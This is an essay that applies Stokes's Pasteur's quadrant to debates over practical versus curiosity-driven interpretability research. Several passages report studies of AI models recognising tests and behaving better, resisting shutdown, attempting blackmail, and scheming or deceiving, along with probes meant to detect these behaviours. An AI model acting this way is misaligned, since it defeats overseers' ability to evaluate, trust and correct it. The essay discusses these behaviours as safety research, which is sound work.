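# Pasteur's quadrant and use-inspired basic research as a model for interpretability

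## Stokes's two questions about research, and the interpretability work they are asked to sort

Pasteur's quadrant is a name for research that seeks general understanding of a problem the researcher took up because people needed it solved. In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, the American political scientist Donald Stokes (1997) proposed sorting research by two separate questions: does it aim at fundamental understanding, and does a practical use guide it? He called research that meets both criteria use-inspired basic research, and named its place in the scheme after the French chemist Louis Pasteur.

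Stokes was a professor and former dean at Princeton (Education Week, 2003), and his book came out after his death. It is about how the United States government should think about funding science. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks now disagree about whether practical safety problems, curiosity, or both should guide their work, and some have borrowed Stokes's scheme to argue the point. His original scheme differs slightly from the version that usually circulates.

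### The line from basic to applied

Stokes was arguing against Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American military research during the Second World War. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Bush how the government could aid research in peacetime. Bush replied in 1945 with *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which the National Science Foundation (2023) has reissued. He wrote that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends". In his account, it produces general knowledge of nature and its laws, which helps with many practical problems but may not completely solve any of them, and applied research provides the complete solutions.

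Bush based his case for public funding on the unpredictability of basic research. Nobody can forecast what one investigation will yield, and many important discoveries came from experiments with quite different purposes. But Bush thought it statistically certain that, across enough investigations, some would prove highly useful. He called basic research scientific capital, the fund on which applications draw, and also the "pacemaker of technological progress". He gave the example of radar, since many of the people who led its development had spent the years before the war exploring the atomic nucleus. He also worried about the balance between basic and applied research. By his estimates, industry and government, whose research was almost entirely applied, spent six times as much on research as universities and research institutes did in 1930, and nearly ten times as much in 1940.

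The stronger claim that a concern for use harms basic science appears in an appendix by a committee under Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University. The committee described a "perverse law governing research", under which pressure for immediate results always leads applied research to drive out pure research unless somebody deliberately protects pure research. Stokes later credited this law to Bush and compared it to Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. The attribution is loose, although Bush leans the same way in his own chapters when he asks for institutions free from commercial pressure.

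Bush and the committee knew about mixed cases. The committee granted that industrial scientists may tackle specific problems from a fundamental point of view, and Bush described much government research as "intermediate in character" between basic and applied. Calling this research "intermediate" places it on a single line from basic to applied, where mixed work can only go somewhere in the middle.

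In *Completing the Bush Model*, the text of a December 1994 talk, Stokes separated two pictures of research that had grown out of Bush's report. The first is a spectrum from basic to applied research, on which a project that moves towards use must move away from understanding. The second, now known as the linear model, adds time to the spectrum. Basic research comes first, applied research turns its results towards a purpose, development follows, and production or operations come last. Stokes read Bush as defining basic research by its search for general laws. He took Bush's phrase about practical ends to be an observation that later readers turned into a definition.

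Stokes gives a political explanation for why the pictures lasted. After the war, American scientists wanted to keep the government's money but be free of its control. Bush proposed a single research foundation, well insulated from politics, but that plan failed. By the time the National Science Foundation was created in 1950, other agencies had taken charge of nuclear, military and medical research, which left the new body with mostly pure science in universities. It could therefore readily endorse the doctrine that technology comes from pure science. Stokes thought that if one agency had been required to serve all the federal government's scientific needs, the idea of research without practical ends would have come under intolerable pressure.

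Abraham Flexner, the founder of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, believed that thinking about use spoils science. Buck (2022), in *Should We Abandon the Distinction Between Basic and Applied Research?*, quotes his claim that the world would never have had the benefits of bacteriology from Pasteur and his fellow bacteriologists "if the idea of possible use had permeated their minds". Stokes used Pasteur as an example to argue that concern for use does not spoil science.

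### Two axes and four cells

Stokes used Pasteur to show the problem with placing research on a single line from basic to applied. The midpoint represents a moderate interest in both goals, but Pasteur pursued both as far as he could, so he belongs at both ends of the line. Stokes therefore folded the basic half of the line upwards by ninety degrees at the midpoint, turning the two halves into separate axes. Pasteur then becomes a single point, high on both.

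The vertical axis, the quest for understanding, is how far a body of research aims at fundamental knowledge of how something works. The horizontal axis, consideration of use, is how far a practical need motivates it. Both are matters of degree, and Stokes divided each into yes and no only because people like dichotomies. This gives four cells.

| | No consideration of use | Consideration of use |
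|---|---|---|
| **Quest for understanding** | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **No quest for understanding** | No name | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Niels Bohr represents pure basic research because he had no immediate use in mind while he searched for a model of the atom. Stokes added that Bohr's ideas went on to remake the world. A project's place in the table depends on what motivated the work, not on what came of it, so the later usefulness of atomic physics does not move Bohr to the right-hand column.

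Thomas Edison is Stokes's example of pure applied research. By his account, Edison would not give himself or his staff five minutes to consider the wider significance of what they found while developing commercial electric light. One night Edison heated a filament in a vacuum and observed what physicists now call the Edison effect. He recorded it in his notebook and moved on. Stokes repeats the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's suggestion that Edison might have shared a Nobel prize for discovering the electron if he had followed up on the observation.

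Stokes put the economist John Maynard Keynes alongside Pasteur in the quadrant. Keynes wanted to understand how economies work at the deepest level in order to relieve the misery of a depression. Stokes added the chemists who built the synthetic dye industry and the founders of modern demography. He also liked the historian of science Gerald Holton's description of research centred on a patch of basic ignorance "that lies at the heart of a social problem".

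The remaining cell is for research with neither aim. In his talk Stokes said only that it was not empty, but he described it in the book, in a passage that Klahr (2019) quotes at length in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*. Research in this cell systematically explores particular phenomena without seeking a general explanation or an application. Curiosity about particular things may drive it, much as curiosity about general things drives the work in Bohr's cell. Stokes's example was the research on the markings and incidence of species behind Peterson's guide to North American birds. He wrote that bird watchers might want to call the cell Peterson's quadrant, but he thought the example too limited to justify the name.

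The nameless cell does some logical work. On a spectrum, less of one aim has to mean more of the other, so research that is low on both could not exist. It does exist, and Stokes took that as evidence that he had a real plane and had not merely bent the old line into a prettier shape. (Bowman's committee had noticed similar work fifty years earlier. It set aside a category of "background research" for maps, physical constants and descriptions of species.)

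Because the table sorts bodies of research, one person can belong in several cells. Stokes distinguished the mature Pasteur from the young crystallographer who studied racemic acid, whom he considered a pure explorer.

### Pasteur in the brewery

The two aims are easiest to see together in Pasteur's studies of fermentation. In 1854 he became dean of the new science faculty at Lille, in a region where manufacturers fermented beet sugar into alcohol. One of them, a M. Bigo, found that his beets had stopped producing alcohol and begged Pasteur to investigate. The American Council on Science and Health retells the story in *How Louis Pasteur Beat a Beet Problem and Changed Medicine Forever*.

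Pasteur also had his own scientific reason to study the fermentation of beet juice. In 1855 he had shown that one of the alcohols it produces is optically active, meaning that it rotates polarised light. From his work on crystals, he attributed this property to an asymmetry in the molecule. Sugar is optically active too, but he thought its structure was too different from the alcohol's for the asymmetry to have simply carried over. He concluded that something in the vat must have produced it, and he suspected that it was alive. Historians disagree about whether industrial problems or crystallography did more to draw him to fermentation. The disagreement matters little for Stokes's argument, because both motives were present from an early stage.

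The scientific question was what fermentation is. Justus von Liebig, the leading chemist of the day, held that it was a chemical decomposition that did not depend on the yeast being alive. Pasteur argued in 1857 that a living microbe, different from the yeast that makes alcohol, turns sugar into lactic acid. For a distiller, this meant that a sour vat had the wrong organism growing in it. In 1861 Pasteur reported microbes that produce butyric acid by fermentation and live without oxygen. He then moved towards a general account in which fermentation is how organisms live when free oxygen runs out. Yeast with plenty of air multiplies fast and makes little alcohol for its weight, while yeast without air grows slowly and breaks down far more sugar.

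That result belongs to physiology, but a brewer can immediately use it to decide when to let air into the vat and when to keep it out. The claim that each fermentation has its own microbe likewise showed winemakers that spoiled wine was contaminated, and gentle heating to kill the contaminants became pasteurisation. In a June 1879 preface to the English version of his work on fermentation, Pasteur thanked brewers and manufacturers in Chamalières, Marseilles and Reims for opening their establishments to him. The first part of that work begins with the relations between oxygen and yeast, and with the question of why fruit does not ferment while its skin is whole.

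So the answer to both questions is yes, and both aims shaped Pasteur's work. A consultant who cared only about M. Bigo's output could have stopped once a clean batch of yeast restored it, with no reason to ask whether life needs oxygen. A biologist with no interest in industry could have asked that question, but probably wouldn't have reached it by studying beer, wine and vinegar, which gave Pasteur so many different fermentations to compare. Stokes argued that nobody could understand the mature Pasteur's science without knowing how much he had use in mind.

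Pasteur's work in the breweries is better evidence for Stokes than his often-cited remark that there is no such category as applied science, only sciences and their applications, bound together like a tree and its fruit. The Roots of Progress, in *Pasteur's quadrant*, quotes the remark to show that Pasteur joined the two. But Bush could have used the same image, because fruit comes after the tree. The same essay doubts that the two aims ever operated at the same moment and sees Pasteur switching quickly between them, which is one of several objections that critics have made to Stokes's scheme.

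### Two paths that sometimes meet

Stokes needed a second diagram because the linear model is a claim about time, which his four-cell table doesn't show. Klahr thinks this second diagram matters much more than the famous table and complains that hardly anyone cites it.

Stokes described two "loosely coupled" paths, one from existing to improved understanding and the other from existing to improved technology. Understanding often advances through pure basic research with very little help from technology, and technology often advances through engineering, design or tinkering at the bench with no new help from science. Use-inspired basic research connects the two paths. It draws on existing understanding and existing technology and can improve both, so work on either path can contribute to the other.

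Irving Langmuir's career shows that technology can give science new phenomena to explain, which the linear model does not allow for. Langmuir, a physical chemist, became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric was manufacturing. No scientist had seen such surfaces, because nobody had made them before. Working out their physics advanced both science and technology, winning him a Nobel prize and giving General Electric the basis for patents that protected its market for years.

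In the discussion after his talk, recorded in Columbia University's *Science The Endless Frontier 1945-1995* (1994), Stokes also claimed that successes in Pasteur's quadrant tend to produce more pure science in related areas. His example was recombinant DNA, which had set off an explosion of pure research in molecular biology. Klahr adds a less direct example, in which practical problems with Edison's power networks eventually led to highly abstract mathematical theories of network complexity.

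These selected cases are enough to refute the view that technology always follows basic science, since that takes only one good counterexample. But they can't show how much of science passes through the middle of the diagram, or whether research there achieves more than research elsewhere, because answering those questions requires counting.

Readers disagree about whether Stokes meant to rank the cells. *RIP*, an article on the basic/applied dichotomy in Issues in Science and Technology, presents him as arguing that scientists best carry out their efforts in Pasteur's quadrant. Klahr calls this a common misreading. Other people added the arrows pointing towards the upper right of Stokes's table, and in his second diagram a project may pass through the middle or never go near it. Klahr is right about the diagrams, but he perhaps makes Stokes more neutral than he was. In his talk, Stokes asked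 for a new understanding between science and government that would "very much accent" work in Pasteur's quadrant, because he thought the public would pay for science that solves problems. He was asking for this work to be recognized, and he promised that pure science would benefit too. This doesn't give researchers a reason to leave Bohr's cell, so anyone who cites Stokes to show that a field *ought* to work in Pasteur's quadrant needs a further argument based on the state of that field.

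### What interpretability researchers work on

Interpretability research studies trained neural networks, especially the large language models behind today's chatbots. Such a model takes in text and computes, step by step, a prediction of what comes next. Engineers write the procedure by which the model learns, but they do not specify what it learns and generally cannot tell by looking at it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the answer in the model's internal computation.

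A handful of terms cover most of the work. Suppose a model is processing the sentence "The film was a waste of two hours."

A language model's *activations* are the numbers it computes while turning input into output. The model splits the input text into words or pieces of words, and each of its many layers produces a list of numbers for every piece. In a large model, each list has thousands of entries, and an individual entry need not mean anything to a human reader.

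A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from those lists. To build a probe for favourable opinion, researchers collect a few thousand film reviews, label each as favourable or unfavourable, run them through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then fit the simplest possible classifier to tell the two groups apart. Training the probe does not change the model. Barez and colleagues trace the method's popularity to work in the mid-2010s, when researchers asked whether they could extract properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer's activations.

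A linear probe is nothing more than a weighted sum, and a toy case with three activations in place of thousands shows all of it. Say that training has produced the weights 0.8, −0.4 and 1.0 and a constant of −0.5. A new review gives the activations 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. Multiply each activation by its weight, add up, and add the constant:

(0.8 × 2.0) + (−0.4 × −1.0) + (1.0 × 0.5) − 0.5 = 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0

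A score above zero means "favourable". The score is usually converted to a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which turns 2.0 into about 0.88. The sentence about the wasted two hours might give the activations −1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. Its score is then −0.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −1.3, and its probability of being favourable is about 0.21. A probe for dishonesty uses the same arithmetic and differs only in its labels, but good labels for dishonesty are much harder to get.

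The three weights can also be pictured as an arrow in space. If the activations are the coordinates of a point in that space, the point's score is higher the further it lies along the arrow. Researchers call such an arrow a *direction*, here a direction for favourable opinion. Many of them suspect that models represent a good number of concepts in roughly this way, and much of the work on probes depends on that being approximately true.

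*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model is running. Adding the arrow (0.8, −0.4, 1.0) once to the activations of the unhappy review changes them to −0.2, 0.1 and 1.2. The probe's score rises from −1.3 to 0.5, and its verdict flips. The arithmetic guarantees this, so any discovery lies in what the model writes next. If it praises the film, the direction has some causal effect on the model's behaviour. If it still complains, the probe may have found information that is present in the activations but that the model doesn't use. For this reason, Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

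A *circuit* is a set of connected components inside the model that together carry out a computation researchers can describe. The standard example is a small circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose the name "Anna Petrova" appears early in a story and the model has just reached "Anna" again. One component has already tagged each word with the word before it, so "Petrova" has the tag "preceded by Anna". A later component, which researchers call an induction head, finds the earlier word whose tag matches the current word and raises the probability that this word, "Petrova", comes next. To check such an account, researchers disable the components and see whether the model loses the ability. If the account is correct, it shows how the model uses the information, whereas a probe shows only that the information is present.

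The last term is *sparse autoencoder*. Researchers would like to read a model neuron by neuron, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They hope that each feature has one meaning. For the film sentence, three features out of tens of thousands might make up most of the combination: one active on texts about cinema, one on disappointment and one on lost time. A person guesses these labels after looking at the texts that activate each feature. The method is attractive because researchers don't have to choose the property in advance, as they do with a probe. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 it had been applied to models with billions of parameters.

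### Which cell?

Where one of these tools falls in Stokes's table depends on why a researcher uses it. A researcher who trains a probe on sentence length, to learn how networks in general represent language, is working as Bohr did. An engineer who trains one to flag dishonest answers in a product, and would replace it with anything that flagged them better, is working as Edison did. Barez and colleagues credit the probing work of 2016 to 2019 with a "rich catalogue" of information present in activations, and parts of a catalogue like that could sit in the unnamed cell with the bird guide. Someone might also work as Pasteur did, training a probe for dishonesty because people need to catch dishonest models. They would then keep going until they understood how models represent the difference between what is true and what they are about to assert.

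A study belongs in Pasteur's quadrant only if a practical need affects which problem the researcher picks and how the work proceeds. Safety motivates many interpretability studies, but a general hope that understanding will someday make AI safer also fits Bush's line from basic to applied research. Bush expected basic science to serve the nation's health and defence eventually, but he wanted researchers to do it without thinking about those ends.

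Interpretability researchers have not agreed that it should. Barez and colleagues list six orientations within the field, including a pragmatic one built around safety interventions and measurable tasks, and an ambitious one that aims at complete mechanistic understanding. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved towards the pragmatic orientation, while others defended the ambitious one or research driven by curiosity alone. This raises two questions: which cell interpretability occupies now, and which it should occupy.

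## The view that practical safety problems should lead

The fullest case for letting safety problems lead comes from Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team asks more of the field to follow it and work directly on the problems that stand between today's AI and a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

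The argument comes partly from disappointment, because a complete explanation of a network still looks far off to the team. When researchers disable one component to see what it does, other components can compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained, and the error shows no sign of going away. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, while most existing methods study the computation behind one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a companion post, Google DeepMind estimates that a model with about fifty layers can perform about 100 sequential steps while producing one token, but about 100,000 over a chain of 1,000 tokens.

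The team also sees an opportunity in the fact that models now do things safety researchers could once only speculate about, such as recognising a test and behaving better because of it. It thinks the useful results so far came from very incomplete understanding. It regards interpretability as good at finding the main factors behind a behaviour but weak at being complete or precise, so it would rather gather enough evidence about one suspicious act to tell whether the model was scheming or confused than try to prove that a model is safe.

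The team says researchers have some reason to work this way if they believe either that making AGI go well is the main priority or that research should pay off within about ten years. It takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five years. But it would want quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away, because it thinks long-term progress generally consists of shorter steps.

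The team's claim is about where an additional researcher would do the most good. The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop. It suspects that curiosity-driven work already attracts more than its share of people because researchers enjoy it, but admits it can't easily tell whether reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

### From a distant goal to a task for today

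The procedure starts with a theory of change, an account of how some line of research could help AGI go well. The researchers then pick a *North Star*, an intermediate goal that would bring them closer to that outcome. They can rarely test a North Star directly, because it usually concerns models that don't exist yet, so they choose a *proxy task* that stands in for it and can be measured on today's models.

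One project that the team supervised, by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, went through all of these stages. Its theory of change was that developers need better control over fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in a training environment. The North Star was to control what a model learns despite the cue. For the proxy task, the researchers trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. Several methods failed. The one that worked deletes, during training, the part of the activations that represents the unwanted concept, so the model can't learn to rely on it.

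The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make them more confident that they had moved towards the North Star. They adopted this test after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, when improving the autoencoders' accuracy taught the team little about whether the autoencoders were useful.

Once there is a task, the team tries the simplest methods first. Researchers can reword the prompt, read the model's written reasoning, train a probe, steer the model, or write the opening of its answer ("My secret plan is") and see how it continues. When one model resisted shutdown, the team read its reasoning and clarified its instructions, and stopped investigating once those steps had explained the behaviour. A new method is worth developing when the standard ones have failed and somebody has looked into why. The team would welcome a very complicated method if it verifiably worked.

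The team sets a time limit for projects that start from curiosity instead of a task. Researchers should begin in a setting that looks useful from several points of view, such as models that reason at length or real cases of deception. The team holds work on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because the quirks of such models may not carry over to the largest ones. Researchers then explore for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, pausing every few days to ask what the main idea is. At the end they look for a proxy task that can validate their findings. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once, after which the team advises them to move on.

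Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin used this approach to study what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They took text written by a reasoning model and compared that model's predictions with its base model's, token by token. The two mostly agreed. The big differences came at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. When the base model had to continue from "Wait", it reconsidered fairly well, so perhaps it could already backtrack and only had to learn when. To test this, the researchers let the base model write, used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, and steered the base model to backtrack at those points. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They devised this task after forming the hypothesis, which the procedure allows.

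The team wants interpretability findings to be validated against something outside interpretability, such as the model's behavior. A sparse autoencoder feature that seems to represent awareness of being tested is weak evidence. Better evidence would be that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often the model attempts blackmail.

Not all of the DeepMind team's allies accept the time limit. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic starts with an interesting question and tries everything until it understands the answer. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before then. One of his projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", the Assistant being the character that a chatbot plays, and went on for a month or two without a clear goal before it produced something testable. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's group unusually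 successful and attributes this partly to good taste and partly to early access to new models, where almost any exploration finds something. It doubts that many of its readers have those advantages.

### Applications as a test of insight

A researcher who cares only about the truth also has reason to want applications. Sam Marks, whose idea of downstream tasks Google DeepMind describes as extremely similar to its own, worries that an interpretability finding may be an illusion, or may be real but unimportant. He gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier supposedly relied on. A map for a photograph of a bird convincingly picked out the silhouette, eye and beak, but the technique gave equally convincing maps for a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. A control like this helps only if somebody thinks to run it. Marks's more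 general check is to use the insight to solve a problem that nobody can solve without it, since an illusory insight should fail when it is used.

The problem can be a toy one, but its goal must not mention interpretability, so making a model more honest qualifies but finding the circuit for some behaviour doesn't. The method must also beat the best alternative that has the same information. Marks's work shows how hard that comparison is. He and his colleagues wanted a classifier to predict people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender, although their labelled data did not separate the two. Their method found the units in the model that seemed related to gender and disabled them. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training did about as well. Until somebody finds a task where deletion fails and his method succeeds, he will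 worry that the method is only a complicated way of deleting words.

Marks thinks that solving such a task is also some evidence that the insight matters. The DeepMind team is less sure, which is one reason it adds the North Star. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post came out, Nanda says that an objective task helps researchers find true insights, but that these might still be useless unless the task stands in for something important.

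Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), propose a standard for the whole field. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide people towards decisions outside interpretability that they would not have made otherwise. They measure this along two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions with implementation details. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action helps, from an untested idea to systematic measurement.

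A line of work can move along both dimensions over time. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a memory that matches keys to values. They recommended no specific action, so the work was low on both dimensions. Later researchers built on it to edit what a model has learned without retraining it, and their methods are high on both. For this reason Orgad and colleagues don't ask every study to be actionable immediately, but they do ask researchers to compare their methods with ordinary ones such as prompting and fine-tuning, as well as with each other.

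Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable. One reviewer's opinion is weak evidence that a paper isn't actionable, although the authors had all chosen to submit to a workshop on this subject.

Orgad and colleagues' standard is broader than DeepMind's because it isn't limited to safety. A radiologist's decision to trust a diagnosis would count. So does the design of Mamba, an alternative to the usual language model architecture. They trace that design partly to the discovery of induction heads. Their standard also differs from Stokes's scheme, since a study that began in pure curiosity and later changed how engineers build models would do well by their standard but stay in Bohr's quadrant.

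### Is this applied research?

The DeepMind team distinguishes its approach from applied interpretability, by which it means work whose objective is a real present-day task, such as monitoring a system for misuse. In the team's approach, a proxy task only checks or guides progress towards something else. In his talk, Nanda gives a different reason for the distinction, that curiosity-driven research still has a place. The team does want to see more applied work, as a way to diversify.

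The team's programme belongs in the right-hand column of Stokes's table because a practical need guides nearly everything the team proposes, including the settings it picks for free exploration. The table doesn't distinguish between work for this year's product and work for a model ten years away, so the timescale doesn't affect this placement. Whether a project in that column is closer to Pasteur or to Edison depends on how much general understanding it seeks.

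The team separates what drives a project from what it contributes. A task or curiosity can drive the work, and either can lead to a new method or an understanding of some phenomenon. For example, debugging a safety problem in a model starts from a task and contributes understanding, while searching training records for odd behaviour starts from curiosity and can contribute a method. The team believes most of interpretability's contributions to safety are methods, because facts about today's models matter less than learning which techniques work.

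The programme includes both use-inspired basic research (Pasteur's quadrant) and pure applied research (Edison's quadrant). Venhoff and Arcuschin ended with a general claim about what reasoning training teaches, which puts their project in Pasteur's quadrant. The shutdown investigation ended when the team could explain one model's behaviour in one setting, which is closer to Edison's. The rule of using the simplest method and stopping when it works will tend to produce more projects like the shutdown investigation.

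The team also has a two-by-two table of its own.

| | Understanding or explaining | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses model internals** | Mechanistic interpretability | Model internals |
| **Does not use internals** | Black-box interpretability | Standard machine learning |

The team used to work only in the top-left cell. Its scope now includes every cell except standard machine learning, so it covers steering a model, even when this explains nothing about the model, and reading a model's written reasoning, which doesn't involve its internals.

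The table looks like Stokes's but sorts work by different criteria. Its rows are about method, which plays no part in his scheme. Its columns are about understanding, but they count an explanation of a single incident, whereas Stokes had general knowledge in mind. "Other uses" means uses other than understanding, so the table doesn't record whether a practical need prompted the work. Stokes would separate someone who traces a circuit out of curiosity from someone who looks inside a model because people need to know why it lies, but the table would put both in the top-left cell.

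### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the team's change of direction, treats this as the risk present throughout the framework. The harder researchers optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the North Star.

The team raises this problem itself, with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". The detector could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team says researchers should keep trying to break their own proxy tasks, test them on different data, and check them against the North Star, adjusting or replacing any that no longer track it. If today's models offer no decent proxy, the team would usually rather wait,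 as it currently would with detecting deception in future models that might reason in vectors instead of words.

This advice is sensible, but it relies on the researchers' judgement, because nobody can measure the North Star to check whether the proxy has drifted from it. Lindsey's account of his team's work on test awareness suggests a firmer safeguard. Researchers can optimise how well steering suppresses a model's test awareness, but they should not optimise the rate at which the model then misbehaves, since that is what they want to find out. A result that nobody has optimised can reveal at least some kinds of drift.

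*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a stronger objection, that pursuing scores for changing a model's behaviour displaces the attempt to understand it. The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can discover it. Or they can use their explanation of a model's deception to predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. For a project meant to produce understanding, any non-trivial, falsifiable prediction will do. I think this partly answers the objection, but a correct prediction supports only the part of an explanation it follows from, so a researcher who stops at the first success leaves the rest untested.

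### What makes a task concrete

Jessica Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, argues that both proposals leave too vague what a concrete task is. Suppose the task is to help an auditor detect whether a model learned from toxic data. To her, that isn't yet a task, because it leaves open what the auditor sees and how researchers score the answers. A fully specified one has five parts:

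- a *state space*, the possible truths (the training data was toxic, or it wasn't);
- an *action space*, what the auditor can do (flag the model, or not);
- a *signal*, what the auditor sees (the prompt, the model's output and an explanation based on a sparse autoencoder);
- a *scoring rule*, which gives a score to each combination of action and truth;
- an *information model*, the true joint probabilities of signals and states.

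An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Say that 30% of the models under audit learned from toxic data. An auditor who sees nothing does best by never flagging, and is right 70% of the time. Now add a display that shows a warning for 80% of the toxic models and 10% of the clean ones. An auditor who flags a model whenever the warning appears is right with probability

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.24 + 0.63 = 0.87

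The display can therefore raise accuracy by up to 17 percentage points. If only 5% of the models are toxic, never flagging is right 95% of the time, while following the warning is right only 89.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.9). The most accurate auditor would then ignore the display, and no study scored by accuracy could show that it helps.

The display becomes useful again if the scoring rule gives a penalty of 10 for missing a toxic model and 1 for a false alarm. Never flagging then gives an average penalty of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per model, while following the warning gives 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.195.

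Hullman recommends calculating this gap before running a study, because researchers can't learn much about a technique from a task where even the best use of the information adds little. She also points out that the upper limit depends on the task, not the explanation method. An explanation is computed from the model, so it gives an ideal reasoner no new information and can only help real people use more of what is already there. Researchers often tell participants in user studies one scoring rule, or none, and then grade them by another.

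Her objection is strongest when a person reads an explanation and acts on it. It applies less directly to a project like Casademunt and Juang's, which produces a differently trained model and doesn't require anyone to interpret a display, although measuring its success still requires a scoring rule. Her objection is also hard to apply at the start of an exploratory project, when researchers don't yet know the possible states. They could still meet her standard at the validation stage, where the team already asks for an objective test.

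### The record so far

The DeepMind team believes the pragmatic approach has already proved more promising. It has published case studies to support this, but says its real reason is what it has learned from many projects, most of which outsiders can't assess. The case studies show that simple methods can solve problems that matter for safety, but they don't compare pragmatic and ambitious research given similar time and people. It would help to know how many of the time-limited projects led to something lasting and how many the team dropped, but it doesn't appear to have published this. Members of the team disagree about how much priority curiosity-driven science should get, though they agree that some of the field should pursue it.

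## The view that curiosity should lead

People who want curiosity to play a larger part in interpretability make two arguments that are easily confused. Some value understanding for itself, or for uses nobody can foresee. Others believe that safety will eventually require a nearly complete understanding of neural networks, so researchers should start now even though the benefits are far off. Both groups defend much the same work against the DeepMind team, but different evidence would change their minds. If developers learned to make models safe without understanding them, the people worried about safety would lose their reason to continue, but those who want to know what thinking is would still have theirs.

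### Understanding for its own sake

David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) grew out of a workshop talk in which he responded to the DeepMind post. Bau sorts his lab's research by three aims. The adversarial aim is to detect when a model's output differs from what it represents internally, as a lie detector would. The empowerment aim is to help people keep understanding the world as AI becomes more capable, for instance by teaching them things that only AI systems have learned. The scientific aim is to find out what thinking, belief and meaning are. Bau considers empowerment the most important aim and thinks the field does too little of it, but he used the talk to defend the scientific aim.

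Bau illustrates this view with the story of Galileo. By 1600 the glassmakers of Venice were grinding lenses for spectacles, which Bau calls pragmatic glassmaking. In 1609 Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass, built his own and raised its magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. He showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, which had no obvious practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because, for the first time, people have a second example of intelligence, and they can take this one apart and inspect every calculation. He would pursue the questions it raises even without a practical reason to answer them.

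A reader named Davi objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, because Galileo had long wrestled with the great scientific disputes of his time and hoped the telescope would help resolve them. Bau agreed and edited the essay to say more about the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The change makes the example more useful to a working scientist, because it now shows the value of pairing a new instrument with an old, important question that the instrument might answer. Galileo still belongs in Bohr's quadrant, since an important scientific question is not a practical need.

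Bau's case gives a researcher who puts safety first no reason to change course, and he doesn't claim that it does. One critic of the DeepMind post tried to supply a reason, arguing that asking every project for a theory of change steers people away from major discoveries because hardly anyone can say in advance how they will matter. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, least of all before he had worked it out. This is Vannevar Bush's argument from unpredictability, applied to AI safety.

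Defenders of the DeepMind approach replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk from AI without solving the whole problem. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI research that created the risk. The critic answered that AI took off when researchers stopped trying to understand cognition and pursued measurable performance instead, though he admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to the past. Bush's argument also leaves out timing. He was sure that some basic research would prove useful, but not that it would do so by any particular date, which matters here because the DeepMind team thinks AGI may be only a few years away.

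### Ideas whose value appears late

*Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a field might lose ideas of this sort. The paper borrows the term *exaptation* from biology, where it refers to a trait that evolved for one function and later serves another. Jaw bones of early mammals, for example, became part of the middle ear. Ideas can be reused in the same way. Riemann developed his geometry in 1854 as pure mathematics, and physicists needed it for general relativity sixty years later. Engineers designed graphics processors to draw images, and these chips later made it feasible to train large neural networks.

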